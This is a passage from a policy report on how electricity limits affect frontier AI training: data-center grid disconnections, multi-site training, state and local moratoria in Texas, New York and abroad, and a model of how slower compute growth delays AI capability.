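4. Operators reduced generation and brought the voltage down. PJM was back within its operating limits in nine minutes, and the data centers returned within half an hour.

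PJM puts the total at about 3,800 MW, somewhat less than the sum of the two waves. That is over a fifth of the power Dominion's area was using, and more than twice the size of similar events in July 2024 and February 2025. There was no blackout, but *Massive disconnect of power roiled largest US electric grid* (McLaughlin, 2026) reports that sensors recorded the disturbance as far away as Chicago.

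PJM blames the data centers' settings. A site's protective equipment switches it to backup power when the voltage moves too far from normal, even if the grid is about to recover. After the 2024 event, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the grid's reliability standards, found that some sites disconnect from the grid after three voltage dips within a minute. The repeated attempts to restore the line may have triggered the same response in July, but the preliminary findings don't establish that.

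The event is weak evidence about training itself, since none of the frontier campuses described so far is in Northern Virginia, but one training campus could soon cause a disturbance of that size. If EPRI and Epoch AI's forecast is right and a developer keeps the largest run of 2030 on one site, that site would draw at least 4 GW, and one badly chosen setting could disconnect it entirely.

### Rules for staying connected

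Ride-through is a site's ability to stay connected to the grid during a short disturbance. In September 2026, PJM proposed requiring large computing sites to ride through any fault that the grid's equipment clears normally (PJM, 2026). The requirement would also cover existing sites, which would get a transition plan to adjust their settings. The Vanguard USA reports that PJM filed ride-through provisions with FERC on November 16.

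National standards will take longer. Six days before the July event, FERC ordered NERC to submit the first enforceable standards for large computing loads by the end of 2026. Wharton expects these to cover connection requirements and the data that engineers need for their models, with minimum ride-through requirements following in 2027. The draft rules would also make owners and operators register sites of 50 MW or more that connect at 100 kilovolts or above. NERC's draft definition of these sites explicitly includes AI training, but registration is for reliability purposes, and companies wouldn't have to report which models they train.

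Wind and solar farms once had the same problem, because their electronics disconnected during minor faults. PJM and its members agreed on voluntary guidelines for these farms in 2019. Many other grid operators already apply ride-through rules to data centers. In a comparison of nine operators by Song and colleagues, five had such a rule and a sixth was planning one.

These rules shouldn't slow developers much. A site's batteries can power the servers through a dip lasting a fraction of a second, and new sites can include suitable equipment from the start. A utility also has one less reason to limit the size of a campus it trusts to stay connected, although ride-through doesn't add capacity.

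### What several sites have to exchange

If no single site can get enough power, a developer can divide the run among several sites. The usual method is data parallelism, in which each site holds a complete copy of the model and works on different training examples. At the end of each step, the sites average their calculated changes and apply that average to every copy, so the copies stay identical.

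The amount of data is large. A model with one trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, produces one change for each parameter. At two bytes each, that is 2 terabytes, or 16 terabits, which two sites must send each other at every step. If a step otherwise takes 20 seconds and the chips wait for the exchange, the link determines how much time the run loses:

| Capacity of the link | Time for one exchange | Effect on a 20-second step |
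|---|---|---|
| 10 terabits a second | 1.6 seconds | 8% longer |
| 1 terabit a second | 16 seconds | 80% longer |
| 10 gigabits a second | 27 minutes | About 80 times longer |

The sites can shorten the delay by sending early results while the chips are still calculating. With more than two sites, each may have to send up to about twice as much data.

The distance between sites matters less than the capacity of the network connecting them. A signal takes about 10 milliseconds to travel 2,000 km through optical fiber, a tiny fraction of a 20-second training step. But if the developer put parts of the same model at different sites, the chips might have to exchange results a thousand times within each step. The delays would then add 10 seconds to each step, so developers keep that traffic inside one site.

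Fiber is affordable at this scale. Even at $100,000 per kilometer, 2,000 km of new cable would cost $200 million, or 0.4% of Patel's $50 billion for a gigawatt of computing. The equipment at each end adds to the cost, and a new route may need its own permits.

Adding sites also brings diminishing returns. If the developer adds chips without adding examples to each step, the computation in each step takes less time but the sites still exchange the same amount of data, so the chips spend more of their time waiting. If the developer also adds examples to each step, each additional example eventually improves the model less.

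Developers can reduce the traffic by synchronizing the sites less often. In *DiLoCo* (Douillard et al., Google DeepMind, 2023), eight groups of chips trained separately for hundreds of steps before averaging their results. On a small language model, this worked as well as averaging at every step and needed 500 times less communication. In the example above, it would make even the 10-gigabit link usable, since the sites would communicate for 27 minutes after nearly three hours of training. Even a small loss in quality could still matter for a frontier model, because its developer would need more computing to make up for it.

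### How far splitting has gone

Large companies already split training across data centers. Google trained the largest of its first Gemini models across multiple data centers, with links fast enough to keep every chip synchronized, according to its 2023 technical report. OpenAI said in 2025 that it had trained GPT-4.5 in several data centers at once. Microsoft announced the same year that it had linked its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta with a dedicated network so they could work on the same training jobs.

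Training over the ordinary internet is much further behind. In 2024, the start-up Prime Intellect trained a 10-billion-parameter model on chips across three continents. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that the largest such runs used about a thousand times less computation than frontier models. A developer that owns several campuses can install its own fiber instead of relying on the internet.

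Epoch AI is more optimistic about such private networks. Its 2024 study of the limits to scaling estimated that a network of American data centers could supply a single run with 2 to 45 GW by 2030, compared with 1 to 5 GW for one campus. The range is wide because it depends on how fast data centers grow and how much of their power one developer could use. In *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* (2025), Epoch AI outlined a 10 GW run across sites thousands of kilometers apart and judged it feasible. It still expected developers to build multi-gigawatt campuses first because a single site is simpler to run.

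### A gigawatt where the utility offers 400 MW

Suppose a developer wants 1,000 MW and the utility can offer only 400 MW of firm service before it finishes its upgrades.

| Method | What the developer could run | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Non-firm service for the other 600 MW | 1,000 MW except during cuts | The local equipment can't carry 1,000 MW at any hour |
| Solar and batteries, at Butt and colleagues' 6% | About 425 MW | Long cloudy spells; a bigger gain needs a bigger budget |
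| Two more sites of 300 MW each | 1,000 MW in total | The other sites have long queues too, or the links are too slow |

Non-firm service is the best option if the shortage lasts only a few hours a year, because the developer gets almost everything it wanted and loses little time. Non-firm service doesn't help when the limit is a transformer that can carry only 400 MW. Splitting the run across sites can get around that limit, and the developer can start on the first site while it waits for the others.

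The methods can also be combined. If a heat wave forces power cuts in one region, sites elsewhere can continue the run more slowly, as long as the software can drop a site and add it back later. Splitting the run also makes the power swings at each site smaller, though they still happen at the same time at every site if the sites synchronize at every step.

Splitting a run eases the power limit at a single site more than the other methods do. Four campuses the size of New Carlisle, at about 1.24 GW each with cooling, could host a run at the low end of the 2030 forecast of 4 to 16 GW, and 13 could host one at the high end. Each campus still needs its own grid connection, and the run needs the same total power, so splitting helps a developer get around a local bottleneck but not a nationwide shortage of power plants.

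## What moratoria and connection pauses have done so far

In 2026, Texas, New York and hundreds of local authorities stopped approving data centers altogether, mainly because of concerns about power, water and noise. Developers have fewer ways around these pauses than around one slow utility, which they can avoid by splitting a training run across sites or building their own power plant. The pauses are the closest thing to a test of whether energy rules could slow AI.

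### Two pauses in Texas

On August 3, 2026, Governor Greg Abbott told ERCOT and the state utility commission to audit every data center seeking a grid connection, and to hold the projects back until the audit was finished. His reasons, quoted in Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Abbott pauses new data centers until energy, water usage audit* (2026), include affordable energy, a reliable grid and water for communities, but not the dangers of AI. He also complained in his letter that some data centers had ignored a state survey of their water and power use, according to Mondaq's *Texas Pauses Data Center Interconnections Pending Statewide Audit*.

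ERCOT postponed its first group study, Batch Zero, the same day. On September 21, Abbott added a second pause by telling the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits for data centers.

| | Grid pause | Permit pause |
|---|---|---|
| Began | August 3, 2026 | September 21, 2026 |
| What stopped | Batch Zero, and approvals to energize data centers and cryptocurrency mines of 75 MW or more | State environmental permits for data centers |
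| Sites with their own power and no grid connection | Exempt | Covered |
| Ended | No public sign of an end by November 28 | November 16, after eight weeks |

People often confuse permit moratoria with connection pauses. In November a widely shared story claimed that Texas had lifted its freeze on more than 1,800 projects, but National Law Review points out that only the permit pause had ended. Developers could again get permission to build, but large sites still couldn't get ERCOT's permission to draw power.

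About 300 large projects faced delays, according to KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026). The grid pause exempted sites that were both under construction and approved to connect, sites that supply all their own power, and the parts of Texas outside ERCOT's grid, according to Houston Public Media's *ERCOT says it plans to complete governor's data center audit by December* (2026). Projects between 25 and 75 MW had to answer the audit's questions but could apparently keep connecting.

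The best-known AI projects in Texas mostly continued. Chevron plans a 2.67 GW gas plant in West Texas that will supply Microsoft from 2028 without using the grid, so the grid pause didn't apply to it. At OpenAI's Abilene campus, Oracle had delivered six of eight buildings by September. Kern cites an Epoch AI estimate that the last two came online around November 1, in the middle of the grid pause, though Oracle hasn't confirmed this. The first permit after the second pause seems to have gone to SpaceX, xAI's parent company, for a $24 billion data center at Starbase. News coverage of the pause doesn't mention any frontier campus leaving Texas because of it.

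ERCOT had planned to start the Batch Zero study in September 2026 and deliver results by April 9, 2027. It no longer expects to meet that deadline, according to Mondaq's *Texas Demonstrates Expanded Risks For Data Center Developers*, and the study hadn't started by early December. Projects that need it have lost about three months so far. Many can absorb the delay, because most applicants expect to open by 2030 rather than next year, and ERCOT wasn't going to publish the final transmission plan until fall 2027.

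In the short term, the Texas pause could delay much less capacity than it was forecast to affect. BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, estimated in August that the pause affected 49.8 GW of projects, or about 20% of planned US data center capacity. But over 70% of the Texas capacity the firm tracks was at an early stage. Utility Dive's *Texas data center pause puts 20% of US pipeline at risk* (2026) reports that the firm expected only about 1.2 GW to open on ERCOT's grid between the spring of 2026 and the spring of 2027.

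BloombergNEF also warned that data centers could lose $8 billion in revenue by the end of March 2027. It assumed that 60% of the delayed capacity was for AI and that a gigawatt of AI computing earns $1.76 billion a month. If the delayed capacity is the 1.2 GW due to open, 0.72 GW would be for AI. Data centers would lose $8 billion only if all of that stood idle for more than six months. Some of the capacity was due before the pause began, and some was exempt, so the real loss is probably smaller.

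### What the audit has found

ERCOT planned to finish the audit by December 10 and present it to the utility commission on December 17. The findings weren't public in early December.

The survey had more than 250 questions, and 95% of the projects answered, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). Abbott had said that ERCOT must deny a connection to any project that failed to comply. ERCOT then asked the developers of more than 400 projects whether it could publish their individual answers, with no penalty for refusing. Only six projects were willing. ERCOT attributed this partly to concerns about revealing exact locations and offered to publish only each project's county.

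The contrast supports the argument that controlling grid connections is a good way to get information from developers. The audit covered ownership, financing, subsidies, water, noise and power supply. The published lists of topics don't include which AI models a site will train, but a developer that answers 250 questions to get a connection would probably disclose that too.

Texas may soon have a stricter pause. Gina Hinojosa, who defeated Abbott in November, promised an immediate moratorium when she takes office on January 19, 2027, that would last until lawmakers write tougher rules.

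### Nearly 500 local pauses and bans

By early October 2026, nearly 500 American towns, cities and counties had passed a data center moratorium or ban, according to Scripps News' *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026). At the end of June, Chang (2026) reported just over 300 since 2023, the vast majority from 2026, in *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans*. Counts differ because some trackers include zoning limits or expired measures, so comparing them doesn't give a reliable growth rate.

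At least 50 of Indiana's 92 counties restrict data centers, according to Indiana Public Media's *Over half of Indiana counties now restrict data centers* (2026). Of these, 32 have passed moratoria, 14 have adopted rules such as zoning requirements, and four don't permit data centers at all. These restrictions don't affect the computers already running at New Carlisle, the largest site on Epoch AI's list. In October 2026, the state approved a $737 million plan to power a 390 MW Google data center in Monrovia.

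The pauses vary a lot in length. These examples come from Indiana Public Media, the AI Now Institute, La Nación's *California cities pull the plug on data centers* and Greenwood's *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (2026):

| Place | Length |
|---|---|
| Oakland, California | 45 days |
| DeKalb County, Indiana | Six months, expired in October 2026 |
| Groton, Connecticut | One year, then a ban on data centers above 12,500 square feet |
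| Edmond, Oklahoma | Extended to June 30, 2027 |
| Marion County, Indiana | August 2026 to the end of 2027 |
| Marshall County, Indiana | Permanent |

A six-month pause is short compared with the 12 to 18 months it takes to build a large data center, and a developer can spend it designing the site or waiting for equipment. Pauses matter more when they turn into permanent rules, as happened in Groton. The Indiana University institute that tracks the state's counties says this is happening in Indiana too. The new rules it describes cover zoning and land use, so they do little for people who wanted the pause to regulate AI.

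Most of the opposition is about local effects. In an August 2026 Pew Research Center survey, 54% of American adults said data centers were mostly bad for the environment, 50% said they were mostly bad for home energy costs, and 49% said they were mostly bad for the quality of life nearby. In January, the figures were 39%, 38% and 30%, according to Pew's *Key Facts About U.S. Data Centers* (2026).

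On November 3, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures about data centers and favored new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot*. The most common limit was a cap on a site's electrical demand, typically 25 MW. Such a cap effectively rules out a modern frontier campus, but most of these places were never likely to get one.

### New York and Maine

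In July 2026 New York became the first state to impose a moratorium by executive order. The order pauses state environmental permits for data centers of 50 MW or more for up to a year, while the state's environmental department works out what rules it needs. Brookings reports that Maine's legislature had earlier passed a bill to stop permits until November 2027, but the governor vetoed it because it didn't exempt one project with strong local support.

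A statewide pause is harder to avoid than a county one because the developer can't move the project to the next county. It can still build in another state. New York was never a leading location for new sites, and Pew counted six planned data centers there in February 2026, compared with 287 in Virginia and 170 in Texas. Stopping permits in New York is therefore a better test of the politics of a state moratorium than of its effect on AI.

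### Can a developer overturn a moratorium in court?

Hill County, Texas, reversed its moratorium after a developer threatened to sue for millions of dollars. Phil Crowley, who heads the government of Taylor County, where most of Abilene lies, says Texas counties can't pass a moratorium without the state's permission. He expects his county would "likely lose that lawsuit" if it tried. Such disputes are about whether state law gives the county the power to pass a moratorium, and they need not involve the US Constitution.

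State law can also protect projects approved before the rules changed, through what lawyers call vested rights. A new cap on data centers may therefore not affect an approved campus, and may even help its owner by keeping competitors out.

Developers can also challenge a moratorium under the Constitution, most obviously by arguing that it takes private property without the compensation the Fifth Amendment requires. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), landowners made that argument against building freezes around Lake Tahoe that lasted 32 months in total. The Supreme Court held that a temporary freeze isn't automatically a taking, and that courts have to weigh how long it lasts, how much the owner loses and what the owner could reasonably have expected. The Court added that a freeze longer than a year might deserve special skepticism. Most of the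 local pauses last a year or less, and owners can usually use the land for something else in the meantime.

A developer could also argue that a state moratorium burdens interstate commerce. Courts closely scrutinize state laws that favor local businesses over outsiders, but a pause that treats all developers alike doesn't do that. A moratorium that exempted in-state companies would be much more vulnerable to this challenge.

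### Three projects delayed

SemiAnalysis compared each restriction with the records of thousands of projects and found three projects that a moratorium or pause would delay, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. Their combined capacity is about 2.3 GW, with local moratoria accounting for 1.5 GW and New York's pause for 0.8 GW. Projects in the affected areas totaled about 21 GW, so the restrictions delayed about 11% of that capacity.

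Most of the other 89% escaped because a moratorium delays a project only if all of these are true:

- The rule covers the piece of land in question. SpaceX's planned data center near Brownsville, Texas, is on land that the city removed from its limits, so the city's moratorium doesn't reach it.
- The project still needs an approval that the rule blocks. In Michigan, 45 moratoria delay almost nothing, and a Google campus there sits on land already zoned for data processing.
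- The rule is in force when the project needs that approval.
- Nothing else would have delayed the project by just as long, such as a lawsuit or a late transformer.

A Pennsylvania township passed a pause before the developer NorthPoint had applied for the local approval it needed, which pushed the decision into 2027. NorthPoint is still pursuing the project.

For comparison, SemiAnalysis expects 38 GW of new American data center capacity in 2027, of which 22 GW is already under construction. It says this forecast has barely changed in 12 months. As with its earlier forecasts, the firm is checking its own numbers. The audit's 2.3 GW figure excludes the Texas permit pause, and it can't include projects that developers never proposed because they expected opposition. The effect of those missing projects wouldn't be visible until around 2028 or 2029, when less new capacity would open.

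The 2.3 GW is capacity that developers delayed, not capacity they canceled or moved. The AI Now Institute describes one project that moved across the state line after meeting opposition in Memphis, citing xAI's announcement of a $20 billion data center in Mississippi. Opposition explains that move at most in part, because Mississippi also let xAI run turbines without permits. The computers ended up a few miles away, where they use the same region's gas and affect many of the same residents.

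### The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill

The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill would restrict construction, but its stated purpose, unlike that of these pauses, is to protect the public from the dangers of AI. Its findings quote AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton giving a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI will wipe out humanity.

Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* defines an AI data center as any site used to develop or run AI models "at scale", a term the bill doesn't define. The definition also covers any site above 20 MW that uses liquid cooling or can deliver at least 20 kW to a single server rack. A server with eight H100 chips draws up to 8.5 kW, so a rack with three such servers would pass the 20 kW mark. Connected sites with the same owner count as one, so a developer can't avoid the 20 MW threshold by splitting up a campus.

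| | Texas grid pause | Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill |
|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | Protect the grid, water and communities | Protect the public from the dangers of AI |
| Approved sites under construction | Exempt | Must stop |
| Upgrades to existing sites | Not the target | Must stop |
| Sites with their own power | Exempt | Covered |
| What ends it | The end of the audit | New laws, one of which must expressly end the moratorium |

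The bill's rule about construction in progress matters most. Cleanview counted 58 GW of data centers under construction, and the bill would stop those that meet its definition. The ban on upgrades could matter almost as much. The bill doesn't say whether replacing old chips with new ones counts as upgrading, so the ban might stop that too.

The laws that would end the freeze must provide for the review of AI products, protect electricity bills, and ensure that workers share in the economic gains of AI and that communities can reject new data centers. One of the laws must also expressly lift the moratorium. It would be hard to prove in court that a law "ensures" that workers benefit from AI, so in practice the freeze would last until Congress voted to end it.

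The bill's reporting rules are poorly suited to its purpose of dealing with dangerous AI. The Department of Energy would publish quarterly reports on each site's finances, water, energy, emissions, noise and jobs, and could inspect sites and issue subpoenas. But the reports wouldn't have to include which models a site trains or how much computation it uses, so the government wouldn't necessarily learn which sites were training frontier models.

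The bill's ban on exporting AI hardware to countries without comparable laws would start on the day of enactment, when the United States might not have those laws itself.

A property claim against this moratorium would be stronger than one against a county's six-month pause, because the moratorium has no end date and would stop half-built campuses that already had permits. The bill is unlikely to become law soon. Brookings reported in July 2026 that it had gained little traction, although Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House energy committee, had called for a national moratorium. The bill will also lapse when this Congress ends, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in January 2027. The new Democratic majorities improve its chances of a hearing, but President Trump could still veto it.

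### Ireland, Amsterdam and Singapore

Three places outside the United States limited data centers years earlier, so there has been more time to observe the effects. All three acted because of electricity or land, before frontier AI clusters reached today's scale.

| Place | Rule | Duration | What happened to demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | The grid operator in effect stopped new connections around Dublin | From about 2021; new national terms followed in December 2025 | Existing sites kept growing; some developers looked to gas |
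| Amsterdam | The city and neighboring Haarlemmermeer stopped approving new sites | One year from July 2019, then caps and designated areas | Existing sites filled up; some growth went elsewhere |
| Singapore | The government stopped releasing land and power for new sites | 2019 to early 2022, then small allocations | Much of it went to Johor in Malaysia |

Ireland's limit barely slowed consumption at first. Data centers' share of the country's metered electricity rose from 14% in 2021 to 22% in 2024, according to its statistics office, mainly because sites that already had connection agreements kept adding servers. A limit on new connections takes years to affect total demand if earlier agreements leave room to grow. In December 2025, new terms replaced the freeze with a requirement that large new data centers provide generation or storage matching their demand, on site or nearby, and eventually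 meet 80% of their annual use from new Irish renewables. New England's grid operator now proposes similar terms for firm service.

In the Netherlands, a national restriction followed the local one in February 2022, when the government stopped new sites above 10 hectares and 70 MW for nine months. It later allowed them only in designated areas. Meta gave up its planned campus at Zeewolde the same year after opposition from local voters and the Dutch senate. Political opposition to that project did more to cause the cancellation than any general moratorium.

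Singapore is the clearest case of relocation. In 2023 it awarded about 80 MW of new capacity to four operators. Data center capacity in Johor, across a narrow strait, grew from around 10 MW in 2021 to more than a gigawatt by 2024, including sites planned or under construction. Operators there can serve Singapore's users over short fiber links and pay less for land and power. But Johor would have grown somewhat even without Singapore's pause, because demand for AI computing rose sharply in the same years.

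The three cases suggest that demand moves easily when a similar place nearby has spare power. A national American moratorium would be harder to escape by relocating, since few countries could quickly supply tens of gigawatts.

### Moving to another state, the Gulf or China

Projects moving between American states are hard to distinguish from growth that would have happened anyway. According to Wood Mackenzie's *Reality bytes*, Texas had the most planned capacity in late 2025, but planned capacity was growing proportionally faster in New Mexico, Indiana and Wyoming. The Texas pause came months later, so it can't have caused this. A more likely cause is the wait for grid connections, which Wood Mackenzie blames for the overall slowdown in new projects that quarter.

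Texas developers can also avoid the grid pause without leaving the state by building gas plants on site. The bank RBC counts about 38 GW of such plants announced there. Kern notes that three of the largest projects of this kind had no customer, so the figure reflects interest more than upcoming capacity.

The Gulf has plenty of gas, sunlight and money, but advanced AI chips can't be shipped there without an American export license. The United Arab Emirates is building a campus in Abu Dhabi that is meant to reach 5 GW, including 1 GW for OpenAI's Stargate program, with the first 200 MW planned for 2026. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved sales of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips to the Emirati company G42, and the same number to Saudi Arabia's Humain. If each chip needs 2 to 3 kW, including its share of servers and cooling, 35,000 of them would use 70 to 105 MW, or about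 2% of the planned campus. The US government can therefore control how fast American developers expand in the Gulf, regardless of how much power is available there.

China has far more power. It added over 400 GW of power plants in 2024, about a third of the capacity of the entire American fleet. Most of that was solar and wind, which planners count at less than full capacity, but it is still far more than the 15 GW a year of dependable capacity that SemiAnalysis credits to the United States. Chinese developers lack chips, however. The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced chips to China since October 2022, and although it has changed the rules several times, an American frontier developer couldn't simply move its training there. The concern about China is that its own developers would gain ground during an American pause, and the existing pauses are too small to test that.

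### What Washington can override

The Trump administration has tried to speed up construction, mostly by making federal permits easier to get. A July 2025 executive order told agencies to shorten environmental reviews and offer federal land for data centers that need more than 100 MW of new power, and for related power lines and plants. The Department of Energy then chose four of its own sites, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee and the Idaho National Laboratory. Local zoning has much less force on federal land, though state pollution rules can still apply.

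The federal government generally can't order a county to approve a data center on private land. The Trump administration hasn't claimed that power, even though it wants to override state AI laws. Trump's December 2025 order called for a federal law that would preempt many state AI rules but leave alone state laws on data center infrastructure, apart from general permitting reforms. A state that wants to slow AI might therefore find its building rules less exposed to federal preemption than its AI rules.

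Pipelines are an exception. If FERC approves an interstate gas pipeline, its developer can force landowners to let it cross their property, and in *PennEast Pipeline Co. v. New Jersey* (2021) the Supreme Court held that this applies to state-owned land. New Mexico's refusal to let a pipeline cross state land has helped delay Project Jupiter by years. FERC's approval could overcome that refusal, but wouldn't remove the need for a state air permit.

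### Total capacity and where it goes

Planned data center capacity kept rising through the first wave of moratoria. Wood Mackenzie counted 93 GW of disclosed American projects at the end of 2024 and 241 GW a year later, with 33% of the 241 GW under active development, according to the American Public Power Association. Wood Mackenzie's next report put the total at 331 GW and the active share at about 40%, so capacity under active development grew from about 80 GW to about 132 GW.

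New announcements, though, halved in the last quarter of 2025 and fell another 19% in the first quarter of 2026, to 36 GW. Wood Mackenzie attributes the decline to crowded grid queues and a harder development and regulatory environment, and says that established developers are concentrating on the projects they already have. Local opposition may have contributed, but the decline began before most of the moratoria existed.

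Archie Hall of *The Economist* guesses that the moratoria will affect where data centers are built more than whether they are built. The capacity figures fit that guess so far, but they are little help in predicting what would happen if many more states imposed moratoria at once. Texas had 170 planned data centers in February 2026, more than any state except Virginia. A long moratorium there would push developers toward places that have connection queues and, increasingly, restrictions of their own. As those places fill up or close to new projects, a refusal in one state is more likely to reduce the national total than just move a project elsewhere.

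## How much a slower power build-out slows AI capability

A smaller power supply delays more capable models only if it leaves frontier developers with less computing for research and training. Newer chips do more work per watt, the biggest developers can take a larger share of the world's chips, and each of them can move chips from serving users to research. A developer's research and development (R&D) computing is therefore a product of four factors:

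R&D computation = power for AI chips worldwide × computation per watt × developer's share × share used for R&D

A 10% cut in the power cuts the result by 10% unless another factor rises to make up for it.

### Computation per watt

The energy efficiency of leading AI chips has historically doubled every two years, according to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). Epoch AI also reports that since August 2024, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months, while the record for electrical capacity has doubled every ten. Computation per watt at the largest sites has therefore grown at a similar rate, about 43% a year.

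OpenAI's computing power per watt grew by about 33% a year. At the end of 2023 the company needed 1.9 kW for each H100-equivalent (the computing power of one H100 chip), and two years later it needed 1.1 kW. Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's computing power partly from the megawatts OpenAI disclosed, so this figure isn't an independent check.

Efficiency gains arrive only with new chips. When the world's computing power triples in a year, two-thirds of it is new, so average efficiency stays close to that of the latest chips. If a power shortage slows growth, then unless developers scrap old chips early, those chips make up more of the total and average efficiency falls further behind that of the latest chips.

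### From the world's chips to one developer's research

OpenAI's growth in 2025 shows how the factors combine:

| Factor | Change during 2025 |
|---|---|
| Power for AI chips worldwide | × 2.1 |
| Computation per watt | × 1.4 |
| OpenAI's share of the world's computation | × 1.5 |
| Share that OpenAI used for R&D | × 0.7 |
| OpenAI's R&D computation | × 3 |

The world's AI computation roughly tripled that year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), and OpenAI's grew about 4.5-fold. But OpenAI also shifted toward serving users, and R&D's share of its computing budget fell from about three-quarters in 2024 to about half in 2025. The last line of the table mixes year-end capacity with spending over whole years, so it could easily be off by a third.

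*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, predicted that world computing power would grow 2.25-fold a year and the leading developer's share of it 1.5-fold. The prediction for the leader's share was about right for OpenAI in 2025, but the one for world computing power was too low.

### A model of computing and capability

The step from computation to capability is the least certain. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, measure capability by time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI model completes at a stated success rate. The research organization METR, where Becker works, estimates time horizons from tests on software tasks. The paper's model has two equations:

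Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

In the first equation, Y is the time horizon, C is the computation used for training, and A measures how good the algorithms are. If A doubles, a training run achieves what used to take twice the computation. F can be any smooth function. The second equation describes how fast algorithms improve. E is the computation used for experiments, λ sets how much extra experiments help, and β sets how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

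Dividing the second equation by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ ÷ A^β. If E grows steadily, A settles at the growth rate that keeps this ratio constant, which is λ/β times the growth rate of E. A slowdown in computing therefore hurts twice, through smaller training runs and through slower progress in algorithms. If training and experiments keep constant shares of R&D computation, and F is a power law, the result is simple:

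growth in time horizon = constant × growth in R&D computation

Growth here is measured in doublings per year. If the growth of computation fell from 4-fold a year (two doublings) to 2-fold (one doubling), the growth of the time horizon would also halve.

Under a power law, each doubling of computation multiplies the time horizon by the same factor. Whitfill and colleagues inferred this relationship from the steady growth of both computation and time horizon between 2019 and 2025. They also checked it on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, two model families whose members share algorithms but differ in training computation. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within each combination of family and benchmark, and 95% after they adjusted for models that had used computation inefficiently. At the estimated slope, doubling training computation without improving algorithms lengthens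 the time horizon by about 37%.

The check relies on many horizons that were inferred from benchmark scores, and the line flattens somewhat for the largest models. It also tests only the first equation. It does not show that algorithms improve in proportion to experiments, which is why a slowdown has such a large effect in the model.

The forecast uses OpenAI's own spending projections from 2025, in which the growth of computation slows from about 2028. Models would then reach a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years. More distant milestones slip further because more of the progress toward them happens after the slowdown begins. Allowing for the flattening, a one-week horizon arrives seven years late instead of two. Slower spending causes the slowdown in this forecast, but a power shortage would have the same effect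 in the model.

More recent progress is evidence against strict proportionality. Time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) puts the recent doubling time at roughly four months. Under the model, that would require growth in R&D computation to have risen from a little over 3-fold a year to about 8-fold, but OpenAI's total computing power grew only about 4-fold a year in 2024 and 2025. Unless the measurements are misleading, better algorithms and training methods probably explain much of the difference, in which case a power shortage may delay progress less than the model predicts.

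### Illustration 1: capacity arrives a year late

Suppose the world's AI computation is due to triple in a year, from 1 to 3, but half of the new capacity slips by a year. Computation then reaches only 2. On the original schedule it would have reached 2 after about 7.6 months, so it ends the year 4.4 months behind. The lag shrinks quickly if less of the capacity slips:

| Share of new capacity that slips by a year | Computation after one year | Lag |
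|---|---|---|
| 6% | 2.88 | About 2 weeks |
| 26% | 2.48 | About 2 months |
| 50% | 2 | 4.4 months |

The 26% is Sightline's figure for projects in the United States and elsewhere that slipped in 2025. The 6% is roughly the 2.3 GW delayed by local bans and New York's pause, divided by the 38 GW that SemiAnalysis expects to open in the United States in 2027. This assumes that all the delayed capacity was due that year.

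If the same share of new capacity is late every year, the lag stays the same, because last year's late capacity arrives while some of this year's is delayed. If half is late each year, computation is always two-thirds of what it would have been, but it still triples annually. New models might each arrive a few months late.

### Illustration 2: growth slows

A lower growth rate does more damage because the delay builds up. Suppose a developer's R&D computation has been growing 4-fold a year and its models' time horizon has been doubling every four months. Going from 16 hours to 167 hours, about a month of full-time work, takes 3.4 doublings. If the growth of the time horizon is proportional to that of computation, the developer gets there as follows:

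| Yearly growth in computation | Doubling time of the horizon | From 16 to 167 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 4 months | 13.5 months |
| 3-fold | 5 months | 17 months |
| 2-fold | 8 months | 27 months |

The scenario in the last row would require a severe power shortage. With efficiency improving by 40% a year, the developer's power would have to grow only 1.4-fold a year instead of 2.9-fold. At that rate, OpenAI would go from 1.9 GW at the end of 2025 to 3.9 GW at the end of 2027. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's internal forecast for 2027 is in the "low double-digit" gigawatts, and some outside forecasts have the company reaching 5–6 GW by the end of 2026.

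The months in this table are much less certain than the ratios between them. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, 2026), so the example starts at the edge of what METR can measure and ends far beyond it. A correction in March 2026 also lowered METR's values for recent models by up to 20%, so even the four-month doubling time is uncertain.

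### If AI systems do the research

Whitfill and colleagues assume that computation, not research labor, limits progress in algorithms. In an appendix, they add human researchers to the model, using OpenAI's staff growth of 1.6-fold a year. Halving the growth of computation then slows the time horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%, because hiring continues.

AI systems that do research could weaken the link between computation and capability much more. If research labor grew tenfold a year in the same formula, cutting annual computation growth from 4-fold to 2-fold would slow the time horizon's growth by only about 28%. With this smaller slowdown, a time horizon that had been doubling every four months would take about 19 months to rise from 16 to 167 hours, instead of 27. The tenfold figure is only an assumption, but AI is already doing more of the research work. Epoch AI finds that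 OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at public prices, has recently doubled about every month.

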